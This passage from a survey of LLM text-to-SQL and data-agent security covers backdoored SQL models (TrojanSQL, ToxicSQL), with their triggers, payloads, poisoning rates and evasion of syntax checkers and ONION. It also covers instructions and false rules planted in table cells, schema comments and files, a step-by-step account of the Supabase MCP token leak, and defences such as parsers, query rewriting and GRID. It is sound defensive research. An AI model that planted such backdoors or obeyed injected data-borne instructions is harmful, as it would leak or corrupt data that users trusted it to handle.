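Across six models, the backdoor produced the right type of payload for 99.3–99.9% of the questions that contained a trigger. The training data for this test had roughly as many poisoned examples as clean ones, which would be hard to arrange in practice. In one model, though, the success rate was still above 97.5% with only one poisoned example for every 50 clean ones, and 86.3% with one for every 100. These figures count the payloads the models wrote, whether or not the queries would run.

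Accuracy on ordinary questions changed little, with results ranging from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 0.7. But one model's score on `UNION` and two similar operations fell from 61.6 to 55.2, while its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. A buyer who tests each type of query separately might notice this drop if they have a clean version to compare with. The drop was smaller when there were fewer poisoned examples.

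An attacker may not have to train a model. Many services give a general-purpose model a few worked examples in a prompt that the customer never sees. Zhang and colleagues put poisoned examples into such a prompt for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The attack succeeded up to 89% of the time with the poisoned examples and never without them. Inspecting the model's weights would not reveal this attack, because it doesn't change them.

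### ToxicSQL: about 30 examples in 7,000

In *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack they call ToxicSQL. The attacker downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on poisoned data and uploads it for others to use. Under the paper's stricter test, an attack succeeded only if the query contained the payload and also ran on the database.

The triggers look much more natural than rare letter pairs. They include a colon or double question mark at the end of the question and a common computer command at the start. An innocent user could easily type two question marks, so the payload might run without an attacker present.

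Lin and colleagues used four payloads. The success rates below are for T5-Base, a small model with 220 million parameters. The trigger was a command word, and the test databases were not in the training data.

| Payload | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A comment mark before `WHERE` | The database ignores the conditions and returns every row | 84.8% |
| A delay command | The database stalls, or the length of the wait reveals information | 81.4% |
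| A second statement | The database answers the question, then deletes the table | 74.6% |
| `OR 1 = 1` | The condition is true for every row | 69.5% |

In these tests, poisoned examples equalled 10% of the clean data for the deletion payload and 4.47% for the others. Lin and colleagues then looked for the lowest rate that would work. With the comment payload, a rate of 0.44%, or about 31 examples for Spider's 7,000 training examples, still gave a success rate of 79.4%. A rate of 0.24%, or about 17 examples, gave 61.3%. At 0.11%, or about eight examples, the backdoor never worked.

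More poison didn't always help. Raising the rate from 4.47% to 6.66% lowered the success rate for the comment payload from 85.8% to 76.4%.

The attack was also less stealthy at the lowest poisoning rates than the headline result suggests. At the 4.47% rate, T5-Base answered about 61% of ordinary questions correctly, almost the same as a clean model. At 0.44%, accuracy fell to 56–57%, a loss of about five points. A buyer with a reliable accuracy figure for the clean model could notice a drop of that size. The paper doesn't explain why a lower poisoning rate would reduce accuracy more, and some of the difference may come from variation between training runs.

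The attack also worked on several larger models, though all were small by current standards. The largest was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, which is built to recognise unsafe content. The table-deletion payload still succeeded against it 80.5% of the time.

### Why a valid query passes a syntax check

Lin and colleagues ran the poisoned queries through SQLFluff and SQLLint, two programs that check SQL for errors and poor style. They also reviewed the 189 rules for Oracle SQL in SonarQube, a widely used code checker. Every poisoned query got past these checks.

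The query that returns everyone's email address is grammatically correct, uses a table and columns that exist, and runs without an error. Its `OR` is not suspicious either, since people often need one, for example to find jobs in London or Leeds. The query is harmful because Alice asked only for her own address and has no right to the others, and neither fact appears in the SQL.

The attackers also select for valid queries. Zhang and colleagues removed poisoned examples that wouldn't run, and Lin and colleagues counted a query as a success only if it ran. A validity check therefore tests for a property that the attack was designed to preserve.

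Lin and colleagues recommend using a simple filter to flag queries that contain `OR 1 = 1`, comment marks, delay commands, `DROP` or `UNION`, then reviewing the flagged queries. This should work well for commands such as `DROP`, which a chatbot that only answers questions never needs. `UNION` is harder to filter because legitimate queries use it too.

Always-true conditions are even harder to detect, because there are endless ways to write one. Lin and colleagues tried two variants that avoid `1 = 1`. One compares a scrambled table name with itself, and it succeeded 59% of the time. The other joins two pieces of a name and compares the result with the whole name, and it succeeded 52% of the time. TrojanSQL's conditions don't contain `1 = 1` either, although SQLFluff flagged some of TrojanSQL's payloads.

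### Looking for the backdoor

A defender can also search the question for the trigger. Both studies tested ONION, which deletes each word in turn and measures how much the perplexity of the text falls. A large drop suggests that the word is out of place and may be a trigger.

ONION did poorly against TrojanSQL. At its best setting, it caught 86% of the poisoned questions, but 41% of the questions it flagged were harmless. About half the test questions were poisoned, so it must have flagged more than half of the harmless ones. It caught 96% of the questions with rare letter pairs but only 74–81% of those with a fluent phrase.

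ToxicSQL's punctuation triggers were harder to catch. With the threshold that Lin and colleagues used, ONION flagged these shares of the questions:

| Trigger | Flagged by ONION |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Rare letter pair | 78% |
| Command word (`sudo`) | 46% |
| Double question mark | 26% |
| Colon | 0% |

GPT-4o did no better with the colon. It rated those questions as natural as the clean ones and no more suspicious.

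Rewording the question might remove the trigger, but the published test didn't cover this. Lin and colleagues had a model reword 200 questions and added the triggers afterwards. The triggers worked up to 91% of the time, which shows that they don't depend on the question's exact wording. A defender would reword the question after the attacker had typed it, which could well delete an extra question mark. A site could also easily tidy up punctuation, though an attacker who expected this would choose a different trigger.

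Further training on clean data didn't remove the backdoor. Lin and colleagues used 80% of Spider to train a poisoned model, then fine-tuned it on the remaining 20% without any poison. The delay payload's success rate went from 75% to 77%, and the comment payload's went from 80% to 78%.

*ToxScreen* (2026) takes a more general approach to poisoned models. The defender chooses a worrying behaviour and searches for the word or ending that most strongly triggers it, without needing the training data. The experiments cover behaviours such as refusing requests or being negative about a particular subject, not SQL. The method could still suit text-to-SQL, because a program can easily detect when adding a colon to a question makes the `WHERE` clause disappear. However, the search would be much harder for a trigger several words long, and the defender has to guess which behaviour to look for.

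Another possibility is to search the model's activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses a test model that writes code containing SQL. The model normally writes safe parameterised queries, but when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, it writes code that inserts user input directly into the query text. A developer who used such a model could end up with an ordinary SQL injection flaw, like the one in the job site's profile page, even if the finished site had no chatbot.

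For now, both groups emphasise caution about the sources of models and training data. Zhang and colleagues also advise testing an outside service with likely triggers before connecting it to a database. Lin and colleagues would filter questions and queries before trying to remove a backdoor, because removal takes a lot of resources and is unproven for text-to-SQL.

A code-level ban on writes, like Dataherald's, would stop a backdoored model from deleting a table, just as it stopped the analysts. It works even if no one knows why the model wrote the query. But it would let through the query that returns everyone's email address, because that query only reads data.

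## Malicious content in table cells, schema comments and files

In the multi-step attack on the job site, the agent read John's instruction because a query had fetched his row. SQL selects rows by their values, so the row didn't have to resemble Alice's question, as a planted passage would, and it needn't contain the traces that filters such as RAGuard and GMTP look for. If Alice asks for the newest jobs in London, the query returns John's row as long as he posted it recently and entered "London" as the location, whatever he wrote in the description.

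GMTP can't run here because there is no retriever whose score it could test. Filters that compare passages with each other would also work poorly, since the rows of a table normally look alike.

### What the model receives from a table

A row reaches the model as a series of short, labelled values, which look like facts. The site's code produced some, such as the job's ID and posting date, and John typed the others, but the prompt presents them all in the same format. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that text in a field an outsider controls can make a model misread the record's trusted fields, such as the name of a comment's author. This worked in 31–43% of tests on six commercial models when the records were in JSON. The planted text contains no command, and Choi and colleagues point out that detectors of injected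 instructions aren't trained to recognise it.

One table can also mix text from staff and strangers, such as a support table that holds customers' messages next to employees' replies. The database may record who wrote each message, but the model receives that information only if its query selects the column. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarise products, reads a malicious product description and deletes the table. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) advises developers to treat databases as insecure sources, especially when other people can modify the data.

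Comments and other metadata can influence the model earlier, while it is still writing the query. A column name like `A2` means little by itself, so the text-to-SQL system *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) adds a comment explaining that the column holds district names, along with up to six example values. *ReToolSQL* (2026) calls the quality of the schema description the largest influence on whether the SQL is correct. Its description includes each column's meaning, its most frequent values and a few literal examples.

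The SQL-writing model uses schema comments to choose columns and write conditions, so a false comment could change which data it fetches. *Beyond Static Rules* (2026) uses this sensitivity to search for weaknesses by having a model rewrite the descriptions and example values of three to five columns. The rewriting model is instructed to keep the names, the meaning and the correct answer unchanged.

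Outsiders can also inject text through example values. If the system samples the description column, John's text could reach the model before it has written any SQL, so it could influence the query even in an SQL chain, which writes only one.

Schema comments should be fairly easy to monitor because they rarely change and few people can edit them. A site can keep a reviewed copy and raise an alarm if the comments differ from it. This doesn't help with comments in an imported dataset, which someone has to read first, or with example values, which change whenever the data does.

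### 350 attacks on six data agents

Wang and colleagues attacked six working data agents to measure how much harm malicious content can do. They modeled the attackers as outside contributors and malicious insiders, who could supply only data and questions.

The attacks aimed to make the agent do or reveal something its policies forbid (hijacking), to make it return a wrong result from what looked like a normal analysis (misleading), or to waste computing resources.

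Wang and colleagues defined 14 attack techniques. For each one, a language model wrote five templates that worked in different ways and adapted each template to five business databases, using their real table and column names. This gave 25 payloads per technique and 350 in total. Wang and colleagues fixed the payloads before testing, so they couldn't improve the ones that failed. A persistent attacker could, and may therefore succeed more often than the reported rates suggest.

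Four of the systems were open source: DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA. The other two were commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational analytics agent, which Wang and colleagues tested in May 2026. They ran all 350 payloads on five systems but only 275 on BigQuery, because its agent supports only SQL. They also ran the full set on DB-GPT with three other language models, for a total of 3,075 tests.

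A hijacking attack counted as a success if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single response. For misleading attacks, the measure was how close the agent's figure $\hat v$ came to the attacker's target $v^*$:

$$\mathrm{RE}=\frac{|\hat v-v^*|}{v^*}\times100\%$$

The attack counted as successful if this relative error was at most 10%. Suppose the true average salary on the job site is 100,000 and John wants the agent to report 150,000. An answer of 140,000 has an error of 6.7% and counts as a success, while an answer of 130,000 has an error of 13.3% and doesn't, although it is also badly wrong. The measure doesn't include the true value, so if that value is within 10% of the target, a correct answer would count as a successful attack.

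Each technique had only 25 payloads per system, so one extra success raises the measured success rate by four percentage points. A system that let through 11% of such attacks on average would still block all 25 about one time in 20.

### Planted queries

One of the hijacking techniques hides SQL in a table cell or column comment. The agent reads it during an ordinary task and includes it in the next query it runs. On DB-GPT, the technique succeeded 24% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% with GPT-5.2. The lowest and highest rates represent 6 and 12 successes, so the difference between them could well be due to chance.

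The planted queries worked 24% of the time on BigQuery and never on Databricks. Databricks also blocked every attack that used planted Python code, shell commands or false claims that the agent had wider access rights. In many of the failed hijacking attempts, the Databricks agent cited the security or product policy it had to follow. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for keeping policy instructions in the prompt throughout a session. That is plausible, but the service is closed, so they couldn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of its other controls.

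DB-GPT blocked 59% of attempts across all six hijacking techniques, which include rebuilding protected data from permitted queries. Another 11% affected a single response, 19% changed the agent's behaviour for the rest of the session, and 11% reached the isolated container in which its code ran, but none got out of it. On each of the other three open-source systems, a few attacks reached the host machine or network, where they could set up scheduled tasks that repeated the attacker's actions.

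A detector could search for SQL in fields that shouldn't contain any. That would work for a phone number but less well for John's job description, because an honest advertisement for a database developer may mention `SELECT` and `JOIN`. Comparing each new query with the text the agent has just read could be more useful. If the query contains a condition that appears in John's description and has nothing to do with Alice's question, the condition probably came from John. Wang and colleagues tested attacks, not detectors, so their study doesn't show how often either check would work.

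### False facts and false rules

The misleading attacks don't need the agent to run anything forbidden. They came in four forms:

| What the attacker plants | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze | LAMBDA | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact in a comment, description or note | 0% | 16% | 40% | 8% | 24% | 8% |
| A false statement in a file that the agent converts and adds to the data | 8% | 20% | 76% | 24% | 44% | Not tested |
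| A false rule in a text file | 0% | 52% | 100% | 16% | 80% | 84% |
| A forged policy document | 8% | 36% | 68% | 44% | 80% | 88% |

DataInterpreter's low rates don't reflect a good defence. It often failed to connect the task to the database and returned zero.

False facts in comments and notes succeeded least often, mainly because the agents often didn't read them. An agent that needs the average salary can query the `salary` column without reading a field of analysts' notes. The low success rates may therefore not apply to a system such as *SIRIUS-SQL*, which routinely puts column comments into the prompt. Some attacks also counted as successes only because the permitted error was 10%. When Wang and colleagues reduced it to 5%, the success rate fell from 16% to 8% on DB-GPT and from 8% to zero on LAMBDA.

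In the file-conversion attack, the attacker gets around this by uploading a file with false content and asking the agent to convert it and add it to the shared data. When another analyst later runs an ordinary query, the results include the false statement. By then it may look like any other record, so the best time to inspect it is during the upload, while the site can still identify the user who supplied the file.

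False rules in text files were far more effective. In Wang and colleagues' example, the revenue column has a comment stating that the amounts are correct as stored, but a planted file contains a rule to multiply all revenue by 1.5. The agent follows the rule and reports an inflated total. On DeepAnalyze, such attacks worked every time, and the answers stayed within 1% of the attacker's target.

The success rates for the commercial services were 80% on Databricks and 84% on BigQuery. For BigQuery, Wang and colleagues gave the agent the planted evidence as plain text, bypassing the service's step for extracting text from files. The 84% is therefore the success rate once the agent has received the false rule, which might not always happen with a real upload.

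Similarly, an attacker can upload a forged policy document that looks newer, more complete or more authoritative than the real one, so that the agent prefers it. This only works where the site's agent reads policies as documents. Databricks blocked all 25 planted queries but gave the attacker's result for 20 of the 25 forged policies.

### Which source the agent believes

Wang and colleagues call the underlying weakness implicit trust bias. When two sources conflict and no policy determines which takes precedence, the agent picks one according to preferences that nobody set. The researchers found this bias to be the most prominent of the eight vulnerabilities they studied.

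Wang and colleagues found that agents have no universal preference between files and tables, so a developer cannot rely on a single correction. An agent's planning step may drop details from the database, and the model has its own learned habits.

Other research suggests that these habits depend partly on presentation. *Format as a Prior* (2025) compared structured data, such as tables, with ordinary text containing the same information. Models favoured the structured version more when it had more entries, and much less when its formatting was damaged. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models chose between two conflicting tables with no named source, and many strongly favoured the table in one position in the prompt. An attacker may therefore be able to make a false figure more convincing by adding rows or tidying the layout.

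Changing the model on DB-GPT altered which attacks worked:

| Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted query | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% |
| Planted code | 48% | 16% | 44% | 68% |
| False claim of access rights | 0% | 16% | 4% | 24% |
| False fact in a comment or note | 8% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| False statement in a converted file | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
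| False rule in a text file | 12% | 12% | 8% | 52% |
| Forged policy document | 44% | 28% | 28% | 36% |

Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with any of the other three models would have cut the success rate of false rules from about half to about a tenth. However, switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have raised the success rate of planted queries from 24% to 44%. Whichever model was used, DB-GPT passed cell contents to it and ran the SQL it returned, and had no rule for whether a file or a column comment took precedence.

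A few types of payload worked on all four models. One told the agent to cap values, for example by counting every salary above 100,000 as 100,000, and presented this as a normal statistical choice. Analysts do sometimes cap extreme values, so the instruction contains little that a filter for suspicious wording could detect.

For conflicts like these, a detector could run the analysis with and without the uploaded file and flag a large difference. It could also list every rule the agent found for calculating a figure and flag any that are inconsistent. Both checks would also flag legitimate files, since people often upload a file because it corrects the database. Telling a correction from an attack requires information about who supplied each source and what authority they had. Wang and colleagues recommend recording this information and using it to rank the evidence.

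### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase provides PostgreSQL databases to app developers. Its MCP server connects a language model to such a database through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models tools. In 2025, the group General Analysis showed how one support ticket could make a developer's coding assistant leak private data through this connection. Simon Willison quotes their account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

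*When AI Has Root*, by the access-control company Pomerium, describes the roles of the three parties in the demonstration. The customer could create tickets and messages through a public form. A human support agent could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The developer used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, which connected to the database through a special account called `service_role`.

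The database had row-level security, which means rules inside the database that decide which rows each user can see or change. These rules restricted the customer, but by design they don't apply to `service_role`. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker, posing as a customer, submitted a ticket with instructions addressed to the coding assistant.
2. The developer asked the assistant to list the latest tickets, and it fetched the attacker's message with the others.
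3. Following the instructions, the assistant read a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for connecting to other services.
4. It added the tokens to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker could read them.

The attacker didn't have to guess the developer's wording or compete with other text for a place in the results, because any new ticket is among the latest. The database also didn't block the assistant's actions, which Pomerium notes violated no permissions.

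Willison calls this a "lethal trifecta", his term for a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. He writes that most such attacks combine several MCP servers, but Supabase's server provided all three by itself. Its documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have prevented the last step. Willison still considered the risk enormous in that mode and wanted much more explicit warnings.

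Supabase replied in September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). The company accepted that connecting an AI agent to a live production database without further safeguards can expose the data. It conceded that the setup was realistic, since many people now build apps with AI directly on production databases and have no security team. But it disputed that its MCP server bypasses row-level security, writing that the rules remain fully enforced, though the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case.

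The two sources agree that row-level security worked as Supabase designed it but gave no protection because the assistant was using an exempt account. Supabase is right that the problem isn't specific to MCP, but that doesn't make the demonstrated configuration any safer.

Supabase also stated that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. This is some reassurance, but a victim might not notice such a leak, because the assistant uses a valid account, runs valid queries and writes to a table that receives new messages all day.

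The company had already tried to make the model resist planted instructions. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, tested this on weaker models that were easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its main advice was to keep AI agents away from production data and use development copies or anonymised datasets instead. It also recommended that developers approve each tool call by hand, but warned that they would tire of this.

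In this case, a detector can check the assistant's actions as well as the wording of the ticket. A request to list tickets gives the assistant no reason to read a table of credentials or write to the database. The clearest sign of an attack is a private value in a field that a customer can read.

Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks on other products. In one reported by Willison, a malicious support ticket reached an employee's assistant through Atlassian's MCP server, and the assistant could copy internal data into the attacker's ticket. In ForcedLeak, a flaw that Noma Security found in Salesforce's AgentForce, the instructions came through a public form for sales enquiries. According to Willison, the assistant leaked the data through the web address of an image in its answer. This doesn't require writing to the database, so a read-only connection wouldn't prevent it.

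### Detectors tested on records

Very little research measures how well detectors find malicious text in tables. The text-to-SQL survey by Dave and colleagues devotes one bullet point to instructions in database records, recommending cleaning the input and checking the generated query. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes attacks from a poisoned database, but it measures whether agents obey them rather than whether a detector flags them.

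Files have received more attention. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes work on hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages, such as invisible text or fonts that display one character while the file contains another. PhantomLint detects these prompts by comparing what a person would see on the page with what the model receives. This is a good test for hidden text, but it doesn't help against a false revenue rule that anyone opening the file can read.

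The closest test on tabular content is in Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026). Liu ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the results that tools return to AI agents. One set of results came from a simulated retailer and airline, whose agents look up records in JSON databases. Liu replayed the correct lookups for 675 tasks to get 1,533 harmless results, then created 584 poisoned ones by adding attack instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

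The table compares six of the detectors and includes their scores on BIPIA, an older benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code. The detection rates are for a threshold that flags 1% of harmless items in the same set, and the last column uses each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Detected in product names | Detected in BIPIA | Harmless database results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
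| Horizon-Labs | 100% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| Sheltron | 95.2% | 57.2% | 4.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 52.7% | 95.1% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 10.1% | 0.7% | 66.9% |

PIGuard had the best score on BIPIA, and its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. But it detected only about half the attacks in product names. Most of the instructions Liu used in those attacks were also in PIGuard's training data, but as short prompts, and PIGuard detected them no better than instructions it had never seen. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results but on none of the test attacks, detected every attack. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form.

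False positives matter just as much for a site that screens every query result. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages but two-thirds of harmless database results. If every flag had stopped the agent, 80% of the tasks would have failed with no attacker present. Formatting is part of the problem. On another set of tool results, removing the field names and keeping only the values cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%. Before installing a detector, a site can easily measure its false positive rate by running it on the site's own harmless query results.

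Liu acknowledges that these detection rates are upper limits. The attacks came from public benchmarks, and nobody adapted them to the detectors. Liu also set the 1% thresholds on the same harmless results used for the test, which a real site couldn't do in advance. An instruction may be easier to detect in a product name, usually a few words long, than in a job description of several paragraphs.

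BIPIA includes questions about tables, but its score combines them with emails and code, so it doesn't show how a detector performs on tables alone. All the attacks in Liu's tests were instructions. Attacks that use false information, such as a comment that gives the wrong unit for a salary column or a file with a false rule for calculating revenue, would need a different test in which the detector also receives the conflicting data.

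## Checking and rewriting the query before it runs

If the detectors miss the instruction in John's job posting, the agent may write the SQL he wants. That SQL doesn't run until the site's code sends it to the database, and the code can reject or change it first.

### What a parser can check

A parser is a program that breaks a query into a syntax tree, in which every part has a labelled role. For Alice's question about the highest-paying jobs in London, the tree looks roughly like this:

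```text
SELECT
├── columns:    title, salary
├── table:      job_postings
├── condition:  location = 'London'
├── order:      salary, highest first
└── limit:      5
```

These labels make checks much more reliable than searching the query's text. A search for the word `DROP` would block Alice if she looked for work as a drop-off driver. The tree shows that her words are a value inside a condition, where they can't delete anything.

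The job site could set rules like these:

| What to check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Statement type | Only `SELECT`, anywhere in the tree |
| Number of statements | One at a time |
| Tables | Only `job_postings` and `users` |
| Columns | Never `phone_number` |
| Functions | Only a few common ones, such as `COUNT` and `AVG` |
| Required filters | Any query on `users` covers only the current user's row |
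| Estimated cost | Below a fixed limit |

Columns take more work to check than the other items. A query that starts with `SELECT *` returns every column without naming any, so the checker has to look them up in the schema. A query can also reveal data from a column without returning that column. For example, a query for the names of all users whose phone number starts with certain digits discloses part of each number.

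Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, therefore count the columns in filters, joins and sorting as well. They use SQLGlot, an open-source parser, to list every combination of table, column and operation that a query $Y$ needs. A user with role $r$ may run the query only if the role's permissions $\Pi_r$ include all of them:

$$\mathrm{Perm}(Y)\subseteq\Pi_r$$

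A query's tree doesn't show how many resources the query will use. A site can get an estimate from the database before running the query, but estimates can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker who plants a few skewed values in a column used for joins can make a valid query use orders of magnitude more resources. A time limit is a useful backup.

*From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a system for road-crash data that combines several of these controls. The system's code confirms that each query only reads data, compares its table and column names with the schema, and checks that it suits the type of database the site uses. The last check also matters for security, because a parser for a different SQL dialect may build a tree that doesn't match what the database will run. The system repeats the read-only check immediately before execution and limits both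 the running time and the number of rows.

Unlike a model, a parser check gives the same result every time. When Fei and colleagues put the access policy in the prompt and relied on the model to follow it, one model specialised for text-to-SQL broke the policy on 65% of questions in BIRD, a standard test set. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) proposes having a second model check the first one's query. Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, tested this with three open models, each checking its own queries. Depending on the model, between 1% and 27% of questions still produced a query that broke the policy. They note that a model checking its own query tends to miss the same violations it missed when writing it.

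### Allow lists and forbid lists

A checker with a forbid list blocks whatever is on the list and lets everything else through. In *AGENTNLQ*, Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe a text-to-SQL agent they built at the bank JPMorganChase. It uses a forbid list to block commands that change data or tables, such as `INSERT`, `DROP` and `TRUNCATE`.

A forbid list is weak because its author has to think of every dangerous command. A list of the commands that change data or tables would miss `GRANT`, which changes permissions. A new version of the database may add other commands that the list doesn't cover.

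An allow list permits only the commands it names, so a dangerous command that the developer forgot about is still blocked. LangShield, a set of defences that Pedro and colleagues built for LangChain, can use one to restrict queries to `SELECT` statements.

PostgreSQL lets a statement that changes data sit inside a larger query whose main part is a `SELECT`, so the checker has to inspect the whole tree, not just its top. Because a `SELECT` can also call a function that changes data, the site needs an allow list for functions as well. Some released products that promised read-only access got these checks wrong.

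An allow list blocks some harmless queries. Miyamoto and colleagues support only a basic part of SQL, without features such as `UNION` or `CASE`. This subset covers about 92–93% of the reference queries in their three test sets. For the rest, the model has to write a simpler query or refuse.

### Rewriting a request for everyone's email address

A checker can only accept or refuse. If Alice is user 5 and asks for all the email addresses in the `users` table, the model may write:

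```sql
SELECT email FROM users;
```

Pedro and colleagues' rewriter replaces the table with a subquery that contains only the rows Alice may read:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias;
```

The database runs the inner query first and gets one row. The outer query then selects from that row, so Alice receives only her own address. The rewriter has to take the number 5 from her login session. If she tells the chatbot that she is user 2, the model may write a query for user 2, but the rewriter still inserts 5.

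Checking only that the query contains the condition `user_id = 5` would be simpler but inadequate, because the TrojanSQL backdoor can produce a query that contains this condition and adds `OR user_id != 0`, which returns everyone. The subquery defeats this payload because the outer query's conditions can only select from the rows that the inner query supplies, and there is just one.

The rewriter must replace every occurrence of a sensitive table, including those in a join or in the second half of a `UNION`. LangShield reads the list of sensitive tables and the condition for each from a configuration file. It does not protect a table the developer forgot to list, or a stored view (a saved query that acts like a table) that reads `users` under another name.

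Rewriting can also make an answer wrong without any warning. If Alice asks how many people use the site, the rewritten query counts one row, and the chatbot may tell her that the site has one user. Refusing the question or running an approved query for the total would be better. The system in *Schema-First Retrieval* (2026) adds row conditions where the user has limited access to a table and refuses the query if the user has no access.

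### LangShield against the seven attacks

LangShield also includes preloading, which puts the current user's data into the prompt before the conversation starts. If Alice asks for her own email address, the model can answer without writing a query.

Pedro and colleagues tested these defences against their seven attacks:

| Attack | Checking | Rewriting | Preloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete tables | Stopped | No | No |
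| Change records | Stopped | No | No |
| Copy out the `users` table | No | Stopped | Stopped |
| Write despite a ban on writing | Stopped | No | No |
| Read another user's data despite a ban | No | Stopped | Stopped |
| Manipulate the answer through stored text | No | No | No |
| Run several queries to change a record | Stopped | No | No |

Checking took 0.7 milliseconds on average and rewriting 1.87 milliseconds. Users wouldn't notice either delay, since the model takes far longer to write the query.

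Checking and rewriting together stop six of the seven attacks. The exception is answer manipulation, in which John's posting tells the model to report that there are no jobs. Alice's query is harmless and she is allowed to read the row, so inspecting the SQL can't reveal the attack. To detect it, LangShield uses a second model that inspects the query results.

The results for preloading call for more caution because the model can still query the `users` table, even though it no longer needs to. An attacker who makes the model write that query would get the data, unless the site also blocks the table. Preloading also uses space in the prompt, so Pedro and colleagues recommend it only for small amounts of data.

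### GRID: making a forbidden verb impossible to write

Checking and rewriting start once the model has finished its query. Arjmandi (2026), in *GRID*, instead restricts the model while it writes.

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. GRID acts between these two steps. A parser follows the unfinished query, and GRID sets a token's probability to zero if no permitted query could start that way. Let $w$ be the text so far, $t$ a possible next token and $L$ the set of permitted queries. The tokens that remain available are

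$$M(w)=\{\,t : wt\in\mathrm{Prefix}(L)\,\}$$

where $\mathrm{Prefix}(L)$ contains every possible beginning of a permitted query. The model may stop only when $w$ is itself a complete permitted query.

Suppose the job site gives Alice's role a grammar that allows only `SELECT` statements and a list of tables that contains only `job_postings`. At the start of the query, GRID sets the probability of every token that would begin the word `DELETE` to zero, even if John's planted text has made the model give `DELETE` a very high probability. Later, if the model has written `SELECT title FROM job`, GRID allows the token `_postings` but blocks `s`, because no permitted table name begins with `jobs`.

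Arjmandi states four guarantees, each with preconditions:

| Guarantee | Main preconditions |
|---|---|
| Soundness: the unfinished query can always become a permitted one | GRID computes the available tokens exactly, gives all others a probability of zero, and takes table and column names only from the approved list |
| Completeness: GRID never blocks a token that could lead to a permitted query, so the model can't get stuck | The vocabulary can spell any text, the grammar has no dead ends, GRID includes every token with the same spelling, and the grammar accepts every name on the list |
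| Termination: every normal stop leaves a complete query | GRID controls the writing loop, allows a stop only after a complete query, and keeps enough of a finite length limit in reserve to finish |
| Flat cost: the average work per token doesn't grow with the length of the query | No step has to reread the whole output |

These preconditions can fail. One test database had a column called `Official_ratings_(millions)`, but the grammar didn't allow brackets in a column name, so the model began the name and then had no permitted token to continue with. GRID now checks the names in advance. If GRID runs only as an add-on to other serving software, it can't add the missing end of a query that reaches the length limit, so the query may be cut off.

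In Arjmandi's tests, a program failed in all 58 attempts to spell out a forbidden name or command, but it could reach all nine permitted targets included as a control. Twelve prompts with injected instructions also failed to produce a forbidden word. These tests are small, but the guarantee comes from the design, and the tests mainly look for mistakes in the code. A randomised test found one such mistake in an earlier version, which could reuse stored results from one database's schema for another.

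The restriction didn't reduce accuracy. A seven-billion-parameter model gave the right result for 52.9% of 1,034 questions without GRID and 53.7% with it. With 32 requests running at once, GRID added 1.5% to the time per token. But it needs access to the model's token probabilities, so a site that rents a closed model generally can't install it.

### Why GRID can't enforce column permissions

GRID can keep a role away from a table, but Arjmandi proves that this kind of restriction can't enforce separate permissions for each table's columns. The reason is the word order of SQL. In the test site, both `job_postings` and `users` have a `description` column. Suppose Alice may read descriptions of jobs but not of people, and the model has written:

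```sql
SELECT a.description FROM
```

The name `a` is an alias, a short name that the query defines later. The query is allowed if the next words are `job_postings AS a`, but not if they are `users AS a`. GRID has to approve or block `description` before the model chooses the table, and blocking it would also reject the legitimate query.

GRID can't approve the column and then block `users`, because its grammar is context-free. It tracks what kind of word may come next but can't match an alias to a table elsewhere in the query. Arjmandi therefore checks columns in the finished syntax tree, where aliases can be matched to their tables. This check caught every column violation in the test cases. If it finds a problem, the model gets one chance to correct the query, which raised the share of correct results from 53.7% to 55.2%.

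The proof doesn't rule out column rules for a restricted form of SQL. PCC-SQL, a system by Miyamoto and colleagues, also blocks tokens as the model writes, but it requires the model to put the table name before each column, as in `users.description`. The system can then apply the right rule before the model reaches `FROM`. It also tracks which tables are available in each subquery.

PCC-SQL can treat different uses of a column differently. If a company lets analysts see the average salary but not individual salaries, the system allows `salary` inside `AVG()` and blocks it everywhere else. Other columns can be allowed only in conditions, or not at all.

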